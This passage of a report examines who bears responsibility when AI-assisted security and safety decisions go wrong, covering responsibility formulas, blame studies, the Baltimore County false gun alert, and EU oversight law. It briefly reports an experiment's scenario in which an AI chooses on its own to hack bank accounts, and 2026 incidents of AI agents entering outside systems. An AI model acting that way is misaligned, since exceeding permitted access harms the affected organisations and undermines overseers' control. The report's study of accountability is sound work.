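where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before her choice made the difference. The analyst who approved the block on the payroll account gets 1, since N is 0: if she had refused, the account would have stayed open. If two analysts had approved it and either approval was enough, each would get 1/2. The same analyst can thus have a responsibility of 0.08 for blocks in general and 1 for this block. A firm that is choosing a design needs the average, while the clerk who couldn't pay the wages wants to know about the one evening.

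Neither number measures the responsibility of the manager who set the AI's threshold. A fixed threshold has no entropy, and Douer and Meyer's formula counts its effects as part of the automation. Their model divides responsibility between the operator and everything else, which includes the engineers, managers and vendors.

### What people feel and what their managers think

*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) compared the calculated score with people's behaviour in a laboratory. Participants classified cases with the help of an automated system and had the same incentives as the system. The experimenters calculated how much responsibility a rational person would have, measured how much each participant actually had, and asked them how much they felt they had contributed.

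Measured and felt responsibility both fell as the system got better and rose as the participant got better, as the model predicts. Measured responsibility was close to the calculated value in most cases, except for the less accurate participants who worked with the accurate system. That combination is probably the most relevant to a junior analyst with a good AI tool. Participants judged their own contribution fairly accurately.

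Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019), in *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, studied an operator at an Israeli cheese factory with 30 milk containers. When a sensor reports that a container is empty, the operator presses a button that flushes it with detergent. About once a month, a faulty sensor reports that a container is empty when it still holds milk, and the flush ruins the milk, which costs 5,040 shekels on average. The operator can climb up and look inside first, but each unnecessary check delays production, which costs 750 shekels.

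An alert that a container is empty is correct 99.975% of the time. Operators estimated that they could tell from memory whether a container was empty with 90% accuracy. Even when an operator believes an alert is false, there is a 99.775% chance that the container is empty. Flushing it then has an expected cost of about 11 shekels, compared with about 748 for checking it. The operator should therefore obey every alert. His calculated responsibility is 0 because the sensor determines everything he does.

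The researchers asked five people at the factory about a case in which an operator had obeyed a false alert and ruined 10,000 shekels' worth of milk. A control-room operator thought the operator in the case had acted mostly correctly and bore little responsibility. The shift supervisor held him fully responsible because he could have called the supervisor, who had filled that container half an hour earlier. The finance and quality managers agreed with the supervisor, and a production worker took a similar view.

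Five people in one factory can't establish a general tendency, but Douer and colleagues report that the laboratory participants also assigned more responsibility to another person than to themselves in the same situation. The supervisor's argument also needs an answer, because the calculation includes climbing the ladder but not making a phone call. The factory gets about 3,900 such alerts a month, and only one is false. Calling before every flush would save at most 1.3 shekels per alert on average, so the call would have to be very quick to be worthwhile. The operator in the story had no special reason to doubt this alert, and the supervisor's advice looks obvious mainly because everyone now knows which alert was false.

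An analyst who accepts an AI's "harmless" labels could easily end up in the operator's position. In the earlier examples, about one such label in 2,100 was wrong, and a review becomes worthwhile only when the rate reaches one in 200. Accepting the labels is therefore the right policy, and her calculated responsibility is 0. When an intruder eventually gets through, her managers may still treat accepting that label as her mistake.

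### Three arguments about who should answer

Philosophers and social scientists argued about such cases before anyone measured them. In 2004, Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a responsibility gap. He reasoned that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control it well enough, but a machine that learns from experience may behave in ways that neither its makers nor its operators could have predicted. Since the machine can't be responsible either, he concluded that nobody is responsible for some of the harm it does.

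The best reply is that a person can be responsible for a mistake without having predicted that particular one. The manager who switched on automatic account blocking could not have known that it would lock out this clerk on this Friday, but she could have known that it would lock out some innocent people, and she could have prepared for that. This reply works less well for a failure that no one could have imagined. Even then, someone can be accountable, which means that a named person or organisation has a duty to explain the decision and bear its consequences. Other technologies also cause accidents for which nobody deserves blame, and the owner may still have to explain what happened and repair the damage.

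In practice, the difficulty may be that too many people could be responsible. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, credit Kiener with the idea of responsibility abundance, in which several agents could be morally responsible and nobody can divide the responsibility clearly among them. The late wages could be the fault of the vendor, the manager who set the threshold, the engineer who never connected the calendar, or the analyst. If the model learned from analysts' labels, colleagues who mislabelled earlier logins also contributed.

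Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the operator of an automated system can become a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the operator can absorb the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and its makers. Designers, managers and operators share control over such a system, but the operator acts last and is the easiest to see. People looking for someone who could have prevented an accident therefore blame the operator, even if she had little control. Elish's examples include the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France Flight 447.

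However, some operators have the evidence, time and authority to prevent a failure and don't use them. Calling every blamed operator a crumple zone would excuse carelessness. Case studies also can't show how often people blame the wrong person. Elish's idea is most useful as a reason to find out what an operator could see and do before judging her. Those facts would clearly excuse an analyst who had one minute and a one-line summary, but not one who ignored an open calendar.

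The third argument is about what counts as enough control. Campaigners and diplomats used the phrase "meaningful human control" in debates about autonomous weapons, often without defining it. In 2018, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for it. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant reasons of the people in charge and the relevant facts of the situation. The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and accept that they are morally responsible for its effects. If a system that responds to people's reasons in this way can be under the control that responsibility requires, then someone can be responsible for an action that no one approved at the time.

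On this view, an approval button is neither necessary nor sufficient. The payroll system would have met the tracking condition better if the firm had programmed it to require a phone call to the owner before blocking a payroll account on payday. The system would then have responded to something the managers cared about, and the manager who wrote the rule would have been responsible for its effects. Unlike Douer and Meyer's formula, these conditions take into account the person who chose the settings.

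The tracking and tracing conditions are much harder to test. Douer and Meyer object that interpretations of meaningful human control differ and sometimes conflict, and that designers have no way to measure it. A firm could name a manager as responsible, have her sign a statement that she understands the system, and claim to have met the tracing condition. Tracking is also likely to fail in the situations that nobody thought of when writing the rules. A firm can still test tracking in part, for example by simulating a payday with employees abroad and counting the mistaken blocks. The formula is more useful for identifying an approver who changes nothing, while the conditions are more useful for finding the person who could have changed the design.

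### Whom people blame

If Elish is right, people will blame the human who works with a machine. Nyilasy and colleagues tested something close to this in four studies with 1,801 participants. In every scenario, a two-member team that processed bank loans made a harmful mistake, such as discriminating against applicants. The scenarios didn't reveal which member had caused it. Some participants read that the team was a person and an AI, and others that it was two people. Participants rated the responsibility of the human team member, or of themselves in that role, from 0 to 100.

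| Study and condition | Person paired with AI | Person paired with person | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: judging oneself | 47.8 | 40.8 | 7.0 |
| 2: judging another, serious harm | 65.6 | 51.4 | 14.2 |
| 2: judging another, minor harm | 65.0 | 53.8 | 11.1 |
| 3: judging oneself | 58.9 | 48.5 | 10.4 |
| 4: judging another | 64.1 | 55.1 | 9.0 |
| 4: judging oneself | 55.6 | 45.3 | 10.3 |

Participants assigned 7 to 14 points more responsibility to a person paired with an AI, even when judging themselves, although people usually prefer to shift blame elsewhere. Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the effect to participants seeing the AI as less free to choose its actions and therefore holding the person more responsible. Two other explanations, a threat to people's self-worth and beliefs about whether AI has a mind, did not account for it. The fourth study also supports the finding from the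 control room, since participants rated another person's responsibility 8 to 10 points higher than their own.

The consistency is impressive, but the researchers did not publicly commit to their hypotheses and analyses in advance (preregistration). All four studies also used bank loan scenarios, and participants only imagined the work. In a SOC, investigators usually have logs of what the AI recommended and what the analyst did, so they rarely have to judge with so little information.

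When people do know who did what, they may blame the AI more than the person. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026), about 160 people each read one version of a story about a user and an AI system that hacked bank accounts, then rated both the user and the AI from 0 to 100. In one version, the user told the AI to make money by hacking. In another, the user only told it to make money, and the AI chose hacking. In a third, the AI chose both the goal and the means.

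| What the user decided | Causal role: AI | Causal role: user | Blame: AI | Blame: user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The goal and the means | 62 | 82 | 47 | 87 |
| Only the goal | 80 | 51 | 74 | 50 |
| Neither | 78 | 48 | 73 | 49 |

Participants' causal ratings depended mainly on who had chosen the illegal means. If the AI had chosen them, the ratings did not differ significantly by whether it had also chosen the goal. Participants still gave the user about 50 points of blame, even when the user had wanted nothing of the kind. In later experiments that swapped the roles, participants judged the human as more causal than the AI even when both had performed the same action. Adding the AI's developer to the story reduced the user's perceived causal role but not the AI's.

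These results are compatible with those of Nyilasy and colleagues because the two papers make different comparisons. Carro and Lagnado compared the AI with the human in the same story, while Nyilasy and colleagues compared a human who had an AI partner with one who had a human partner. People could blame an AI more than its user and still blame that user more than they would have if the partner had been human. The role-swap result also fits Nyilasy and colleagues' finding, since participants gave more weight to a human's action than to the same action by an AI.

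An approval prompt falls between two of Carro and Lagnado's versions, because the AI agent chooses the command but the analyst agrees to it before it runs. Nobody has tested whether people would blame her as if she had chosen the command herself. If they would, the prompt could strongly affect who gets blamed even if it does little to prevent harm.

People also give up nothing when they assign blame on a questionnaire. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which participants had to spend their own points to punish someone. Decision-makers chose between keeping 100 points for themselves and keeping 60 while 40 went to a climate charity. Some first read advice to be selfish or generous, written by a person or by GPT-4. A representative sample of 633 Americans could then spend up to 20 points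 to punish each choice, and each point spent took three from the decision-maker.

| Advice before a selfish choice | Points spent on punishment |
|---|---|
| None | 5.4 |
| Be selfish, from a person | 4.4 |
| Be selfish, from an AI | 4.3 |
| Be generous, from a person | 6.2 |
| Be generous, from an AI | 6.0 |

Participants were slightly more lenient toward selfish decision-makers who had received bad advice, and it made no difference whether the advice came from a person or an AI. In an exploratory measure, they considered those who followed the AI more responsible than those who followed a person, which agrees with the bank-loan studies, but they didn't punish them more. A survey in which respondents assign more responsibility to people who work with AI is therefore weak evidence that managers or courts will treat those people more harshly.

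Participants also punished a selfish choice about 40% more when it went against good advice than when it followed bad advice. If managers react to mistakes the same way, an analyst risks more by wrongly overruling the AI than by wrongly following it, which would give her another reason to agree. Mistakes in triage are not selfish choices, though, and none of these experiments involved security staff or a real incident.

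### The false gun alert in Baltimore County

On 20 October 2025, police in Baltimore County, Maryland, pointed guns at a 16-year-old student outside Kenwood High School and handcuffed him because software had mistaken his bag of crisps for a gun. The county's schools use Omnilert, a system that searches images from about 7,000 cameras for weapons. People had reviewed the alert and cancelled it, but the police came anyway. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), a joint statement with the county police and a councilman, gives this sequence:

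| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues an alert |
| 7:05–7:06 | Two school safety officials and a facilitator from the county police review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

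The reviewers cancelled the alert 11 minutes before the principal reported it and 17 minutes before the police arrived. The official timeline, Omnilert's statements and the students' lawsuit all put the cancellation before the search, but some news coverage makes the order unclear. CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system that mistook Doritos bag* mentions the cancellation after the search, as if it had happened later.

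According to The Baltimore Banner's *Baltimore County school gun detection system mistook a bag of chips*, Omnilert's monitoring team examined the image before the district's reviewers did, decided that it closely resembled a gun and forwarded it. The district's reviewers reached the opposite conclusion, and they were correct.

CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school has Baltimore County leaders* reported that the superintendent described the system as one in which a person has to verify a threat before the police can respond. That was true of the official route, in which trained staff in the Department of School Safety validate or cancel each alert and the department calls the police only if they validate it. But the system also notified principals and other staff "for awareness purposes", and any of them could call the police themselves. The reviewers controlled only the department's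 calls, and for everyone else their cancellation was a message that might go unread.

The published accounts don't establish whether the principal knew that the alert had been cancelled. The district's spokesperson first said that the principal had not known and had followed protocol, then later clarified that administrators are expected to work directly with central security staff. IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun* summarises the students' lawsuit, which alleges that the system sent the cancellation to everyone who had received the alert, and that the principal opened the original alert more than ten minutes later, sent a screenshot to the resource officer and did not acknowledge the cancellation. WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police after AI system mistook chips* reports the lawsuit's claim that she "overrode" the cancellation, which would have required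 her to know about it. No court has ruled on the allegations.

The four kinds of responsibility fall on different people here. The reviewers' role was to decide on the alert, and they did so correctly within two minutes. The principal had no role in that decision, but her report led directly to the police response. Her moral responsibility depends on whether she had seen the cancellation. Telling a police officer was an understandable mistake if she sincerely believed that a student had a gun, but a serious one if she knew that the safety staff had ruled that out. Legal responsibility is undecided. The students are suing Omnilert, the county, the school board, the principal, several police officers and the safety director, who was one of the three people who cancelled the alert.

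Neither way of calculating causal responsibility helps much. If a researcher looks only at alerts, the software's verdict is always "gun", so it can't explain why only some alerts bring the police. Douer and Meyer's formula then gives a human responsibility of 1, but doesn't identify which human is responsible. The pivotality model gives full responsibility to every part of the process whose absence would have kept the police away, from Omnilert's monitoring team to the resource officer.

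Elish's argument fits part of the story. Omnilert and the district both said the technology had worked as intended, which left the principal's phone call as the visible mistake. Yet she had 11 minutes after the cancellation to read the notice or call the safety office, so she was not as powerless as a true crumple zone would be. The district changed its mind about whether she had followed protocol, which suggests that the protocol was unclear, and the district was responsible for making it clear. The responding officers had choices too. According to the lawsuit, they had the picture but did not review it before they drew their guns. The police department said the officers had responded appropriately to the information they had.

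The volume of false alarms made such a failure more likely. According to WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response*, the lawsuit cites a state inspector general's finding that more than 99% of the district's alerts were false positives that needed no police response. The students' lawyer puts the number at 12 false alarms a day. Spread over 7,000 cameras, that is one per camera about every 19 months, which would be a low error rate for any single camera. But as in a SOC, real threats are so rare that nearly every alert is false. Each false alert that went out to principals before the reviewers had finished was another chance for someone to act on it.

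The district responded mainly with training. It promised annual reminders that the notifications are only for awareness, told administrators to take concerns to the safety director or the executive director of schools, and said the police would remind resource officers of the after-hours procedure. Omnilert said that "a canceled alert must stay canceled", but that rule needs support from the software and the police. The system could hold back the notices to principals until the reviewers decide. That would have delayed them by about two minutes that evening, though in a real shooting those minutes could matter. An easier safeguard would be for the resource officer or the precinct to check an alert's current status before sending anyone. The reviewers had already recorded the right answer, so one phone call to the safety office would have been enough.

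## What does the law require, and who must answer?

When a security decision causes harm, the law usually holds an organisation responsible, not the analyst who made it. The European Union's AI Act, in force since 2024, has detailed rules on human oversight, but they cover only "high-risk" AI systems. Many SOC tools probably fall outside that category, so laws on network security and personal data may affect analysts more.

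### What the AI Act requires of high-risk systems

The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops an AI system and sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. For the software that blocked the payroll clerk's account, the vendor would be the provider and the firm the deployer. The text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The provider can build safeguards into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. If the payroll system were high-risk, the analyst would have to be able to do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

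| Requirement in Article 14 | In the payroll case |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor its operation | Know that it can't see travel calendars |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Bear in mind that she approves nearly every block |
| Interpret the output correctly | Know whether a score of 90 means a 90% chance of a break-in |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Refuse the block, or unlock the account afterwards |
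| Stop the system safely | Switch off automatic blocking without leaving accounts locked |

Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision. A system that acts by itself can comply if someone watches it and can reverse what it does, so a human on the loop may be enough. The article sets no minimum for how many errors the overseer must catch. It requires only that people be able to remain aware of automation bias, and awareness is a weak safeguard. In the survey of software developers, those who had heard of security problems with AI agents reported less caution than the others.

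The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. The deployer must assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and must give them the necessary support. A Tier 1 analyst who can only escalate alerts would therefore be the wrong overseer for a system that isolates laptops. The list doesn't mention time, so if a firm gives a well-trained analyst full authority but one minute per alert, a regulator or court would have to decide whether "necessary support" includes enough time to think.

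Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system. If they have reason to believe that using it as instructed creates a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and tell the provider and the authorities. They must keep its logs for at least six months, tell employees before using it at work, and tell people when it makes or helps make decisions about them.

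According to IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, how closely a person followed the vendor's instructions will matter if the system causes harm. That gives vendors a reason to write demanding instructions. A vendor could tell customers to verify every alert, knowing that a SOC with 1,009 alerts a day can't, and then blame the customer for a missed attack. To prevent this, a firm should compare the instructions with its staffing before it buys the product.

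A deployer that breaches Article 26 of the EU AI Act risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for smaller companies. The firm pays the fine rather than the analyst, and anyone the system has harmed would have to seek compensation under other laws.

### Two people for a biometric match

The Act's strictest oversight rule covers remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that compares faces in a crowd with a list of wanted people. It doesn't cover a door lock that only confirms that someone is who she claims to be. The rule puts humans in the loop in the strict sense, because the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained people with the necessary authority have separately confirmed it.

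Suppose each reviewer wrongly confirms 20% of false matches and correctly confirms 90% of true ones. If their errors are independent, both confirm 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of false matches and 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of true ones. The second reviewer prevents four fifths of the wrongful identifications that the first would let through, but also raises the share of true matches rejected from 10% to 19%. In practice, both reviewers may see the same blurred picture beside the same high score, so they will often make the same mistake. The pair may then do little better than one person, particularly if the second reviewer can see the first one's answer.

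The rule also binds the whole organisation. In Baltimore County, the reviewers cancelled the false gun alert, but the school principal could still report it to the police. Article 14 would not apply there, since Maryland is outside the EU and a gun detector doesn't identify people. But a similar rule would have prohibited anyone in the school district, including the principal, from acting on the alert without confirmation.

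The two-person check does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. People could therefore lose this protection where a false match might lead to arrest or deportation.

### Why many SOC tools fall outside these rules

An AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, or such a product itself, and the product needs an outside safety assessment. It can also be high-risk if its intended purpose is listed in Annex III of the Act, which includes safety components of critical infrastructure such as electricity and water supply. Under recital 55, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, components "intended to be used solely for cybersecurity purposes" should not count as safety components, so software that only protects a power company from hackers should not qualify on that ground.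 *Securing the AI Frontier* (Kulothungan, 2025) treats cybersecurity applications in critical infrastructure as high-risk, which is hard to reconcile with the recital.

Draft examples in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* follow the recital. They exclude software that monitors a power grid's communication networks and alerts security staff to possible intrusions, but include cameras, radar and drone controls that protect the site's physical perimeter. A company could therefore have full oversight duties for the AI that monitors its perimeter and none for the AI that monitors its network, even though an intruder could cause a power cut by either route.

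Other examples are harder to tell apart. A system that detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about critical functions is high-risk, while one that detects anomalies in grid data for an operator to check is not. The Commission excludes the second because it only informs a human decision. Yet Mondaq's *EU AI Act* reports that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk. The final guidelines may resolve this, but they won't be binding. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) acknowledges that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Recitals aren't binding on their own either, though courts use them to interpret the articles.

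The word "solely" also limits the exclusion. The network monitor in the Commission's example operates independently of the equipment that controls the grid. An AI agent that can disconnect a computer controlling a water pump lacks that independence, and a mistaken disconnection could stop the water, so its vendor cannot assume that the agent is exempt.

A SOC tool can also be high-risk under Annex III if it is intended to monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour. A detector that looks for staff who email confidential data outside the company, like the one in the labelling study, is a likely candidate. Recital 55 wouldn't exempt it, because the recital's exclusion concerns critical infrastructure. The Act exempts some Annex III systems, such as those that only prepare an assessment, but the law firm Cuatrecasas points out that this doesn't apply to systems that profile people. A tool that calculates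 a risk score for each employee from past behaviour would probably count as profiling.

### When the duties begin

The duties for Annex III systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It left Articles 14 and 26 unchanged.

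| AI systems | High-risk duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Annex III uses, such as biometrics, critical infrastructure and employment | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety components of regulated products, and such products themselves (Annex I) | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems for public authorities that were in use before those dates | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

Private firms can keep using older systems without these duties until the design changes significantly. A vendor that starts selling an employee-monitoring tool in November 2027 could keep selling the same design for years. It is unclear how this applies to interactive machine learning, where analysts' corrections may change a detector's behaviour every week while its design stays the same.

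Since February 2025, every firm that uses AI at work has had to promote AI literacy among the staff who use it, whether or not the system is high-risk. The Omnibus weakened this duty, so firms must take measures to support literacy but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. A SOC must therefore give analysts some preparation for their AI tools, but a short course may be enough.

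### Rules that reach the SOC by other routes

The NIS2 Directive, the EU's main cybersecurity law, applies mostly to medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, health and transport. It requires their management bodies to approve and oversee security measures and to take training. EU countries must ensure that management can be held liable if the organisation breaks the rules on those measures. If milder enforcement fails against one of the most important organisations, authorities can seek to temporarily ban its chief executive from managerial duties there.

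NIS2 has no specific rule about human approval of AI decisions. But software that closes alerts automatically is part of a firm's security measures, so the board must oversee its use. Douer and Meyer's formula leaves out the managers who chose the settings, and this duty fills that gap. If a board never asked how many alerts an analyst had to approve, it could not easily defend itself by saying that she approved the critical one.

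The directive also requires an organisation to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. An organisation can't report an attack that its software has dismissed and nobody has noticed. Audits of closed alerts therefore help it meet its legal duties as well as improve its detector.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that software makes alone if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Closing a customer's bank account for suspected fraud probably meets that threshold, but locking a clerk out of his work account for an evening probably does not.

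The GDPR makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. Its recitals mention fraud monitoring and the security of a service as purposes for which a law might authorise automated decisions. If a firm relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

Article 22 of the GDPR still applies if a person merely clicks "approve" on an automated decision. European data protection authorities expect the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this idea to drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for suspected fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that their involvement was little more than symbolic. The same year, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's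 score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

Reversing 1% of an AI's blocks doesn't by itself prove that an analyst's review is symbolic, since the AI may be right 99% of the time. A court would also need to know what evidence she had and how long she spent on each case. These rules may change, because the EU is still negotiating a separate package on data and cybersecurity. The law firm Freshfields expects an agreement in the first half of 2027.

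### A security chief's conviction in the United States

The best-known US criminal case against a security officer concerned what he did after a breach. In 2016, hackers stole data on about 57 million Uber users and drivers. Joe Sullivan, the company's chief security officer, arranged to pay the hackers $100,000 through Uber's reward programme for people who report security flaws. The hackers signed agreements that falsely stated they had taken no data. The Federal Trade Commission was then investigating Uber's security because of an earlier breach, and Sullivan did not tell the commission about the new one.

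A jury convicted him in 2022 of obstructing the investigation and concealing a crime. The judge sentenced him to three years' probation, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in 2025. Prosecutors charged him over the concealment, not for failing to keep the hackers out. The case would therefore be a serious warning to a manager tempted to alter the record of a wrong AI verdict, but it is no precedent for punishing an analyst who trusted that verdict.

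### Can an oversight rule make things worse?

The legal scholar Ben Green argues that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. His article *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies. Some restrict decisions made by software alone, some require that officials be free to override the software, and others require "meaningful" human input. All assume that people can catch the software's mistakes. Green reviews research suggesting people mostly can't, because they follow wrong advice and often override correct advice.

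He argues that such rules are then worse than useless. A government agency can answer concerns about a flawed algorithm by pointing to the official who makes the final decision. The agency can use the algorithm while the official takes the blame when it fails, and the rule makes this arrangement look safe. This extends Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone from single accidents to the law.

The phishing trial supports part of this argument, because the analysts missed about half of the AI agent's mistakes and overruled some of its correct verdicts. A firm that cited their review as proof of safety would have misled its customers. But Green wrote about government decisions such as criminal sentencing and welfare benefits, where an agency can often go back to deciding without the algorithm. A SOC that switched off its AI would leave more alerts uninvestigated. So a SOC with poor oversight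 has reason to stop claiming that its analysts catch the AI's mistakes, but not necessarily to stop using the AI.

Green proposes requiring evidence that oversight works instead of assuming it. Agencies would have to justify using an algorithm at all and show by experiment that the planned oversight is effective. The public would then review that evidence before the agency could adopt the system. Public review would suit a SOC badly, because a published list of the attacks its analysts miss would help attackers. A regulator or independent auditor could examine the results in confidence instead.

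The AI Act requires effective oversight but doesn't explicitly require a test of whether the overseers catch errors. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss before 2 Aug* advises deployers to be ready to show how they use and monitor each system, what they log and how they escalate problems. Such evidence can prove that a firm has a procedure without showing that the procedure works.

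The planted test cases described earlier would give much stronger evidence, because they show what share of the AI's mistakes the analysts catch. A regulator could require each firm to set a minimum share before the test and state what it will do if its analysts fall short, such as giving them more time or changing which alerts they see. Without that commitment, a firm could publish any result and call its oversight effective.

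### Who answered when AI agents entered outside systems

In 2026, AI agents from several developers entered other organisations' computer systems. OpenAI answered for its case at an Australian parliamentary hearing, and Meta attributed its case to a testing partner's misconfiguration. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the European Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

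In each case, the explanation had to come from a company rather than from an employee who had approved a command. That is better than blaming the nearest operator, but accountability also means bearing the consequences. A parliamentary hearing can make a company explain itself in public, though it doesn't compensate the organisation whose systems the agent entered.

Meta's explanation may be accurate, but it doesn't settle whether Meta is also responsible. Even when a partner's mistake is the immediate cause of an intrusion, the company that commissioned the test can remain responsible for choosing the partner and checking its precautions. The vendor and the firm in the payroll case could have the same dispute. Their contract should state who must check the settings before the system starts, because each has a reason to blame the other after an incident.

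The EU's code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI models commits signatories to assign four responsibilities for the most serious risks: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains how to do this and adds that the people responsible must receive enough staff, money, information and computing power. But the code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it in 2025. It also covers responsibilities within a developer, so it wouldn't settle a dispute between a developer and its testing partner.

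### What a decision record must hold

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically. For remote biometric identification, Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12* lists the minimum: when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match, and who verified it. An investigator could use such a log to find the two reviewers, but not to judge whether they had a fair chance of noticing a mistake. For the blocked payroll account, a useful record would look like this:

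| What to record | Example entry | What an investigator can learn |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI concluded | Break-in, 94% confidence; recommends a block; model version and threshold | Whether the AI was wrong, and which settings it used |
| What the person was shown | The login's location and the AI's explanation, but no travel calendar | Whether she could have noticed the mistake |
| How long she had | Decided after 40 seconds, with 60 alerts waiting | Whether a proper check was possible |
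| What authority she held | Could approve or refuse the block, but not delay it to phone the clerk | Whether she could have acted on her doubts |
| Who owned the system | The manager who set the threshold and could switch off blocking | Who could have changed the design |

The record should preserve the screen as the analyst saw it. Ordinary logs show what data the firm held, which makes it easy to say later that she should have found the calendar. *Towards User-Centred Design of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Law Enforcement* (Nowack, Alrajeh and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with UK criminal investigators, who wanted the AI to justify its output, and suggests adding a confidence score. A firm should save the justification and the score at the time of the decision, because a language model may give a different explanation if asked again.

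Software can record most of this automatically, although the recorded time may include interruptions. The firm should also record what happens after the decision. In Baltimore County, the record of the cancelled gun alert was correct, but investigators also needed to know who had received the cancellation and whether they had read it. When the software closes an alert by itself, the firm should record that nobody reviewed it and who authorised automatic closure.

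The AI Act requires records from high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, which may be too short because some intruders stay hidden for longer. Keeping detailed records for years has a drawback, because they also show how analysts work. If managers use the recorded decision times to rank staff by speed, analysts will have a reason to approve alerts faster. The firm should therefore restrict who can read the records. It should also prevent anyone, including the system's owner, from changing them after an incident.

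The owner's entry should name a person with the power and budget to change the system. "The security team" is too vague, because everyone in it can assume that someone else is responsible. A firm that can't name an owner should not switch the system on, because the analyst would be the only person named on the record.
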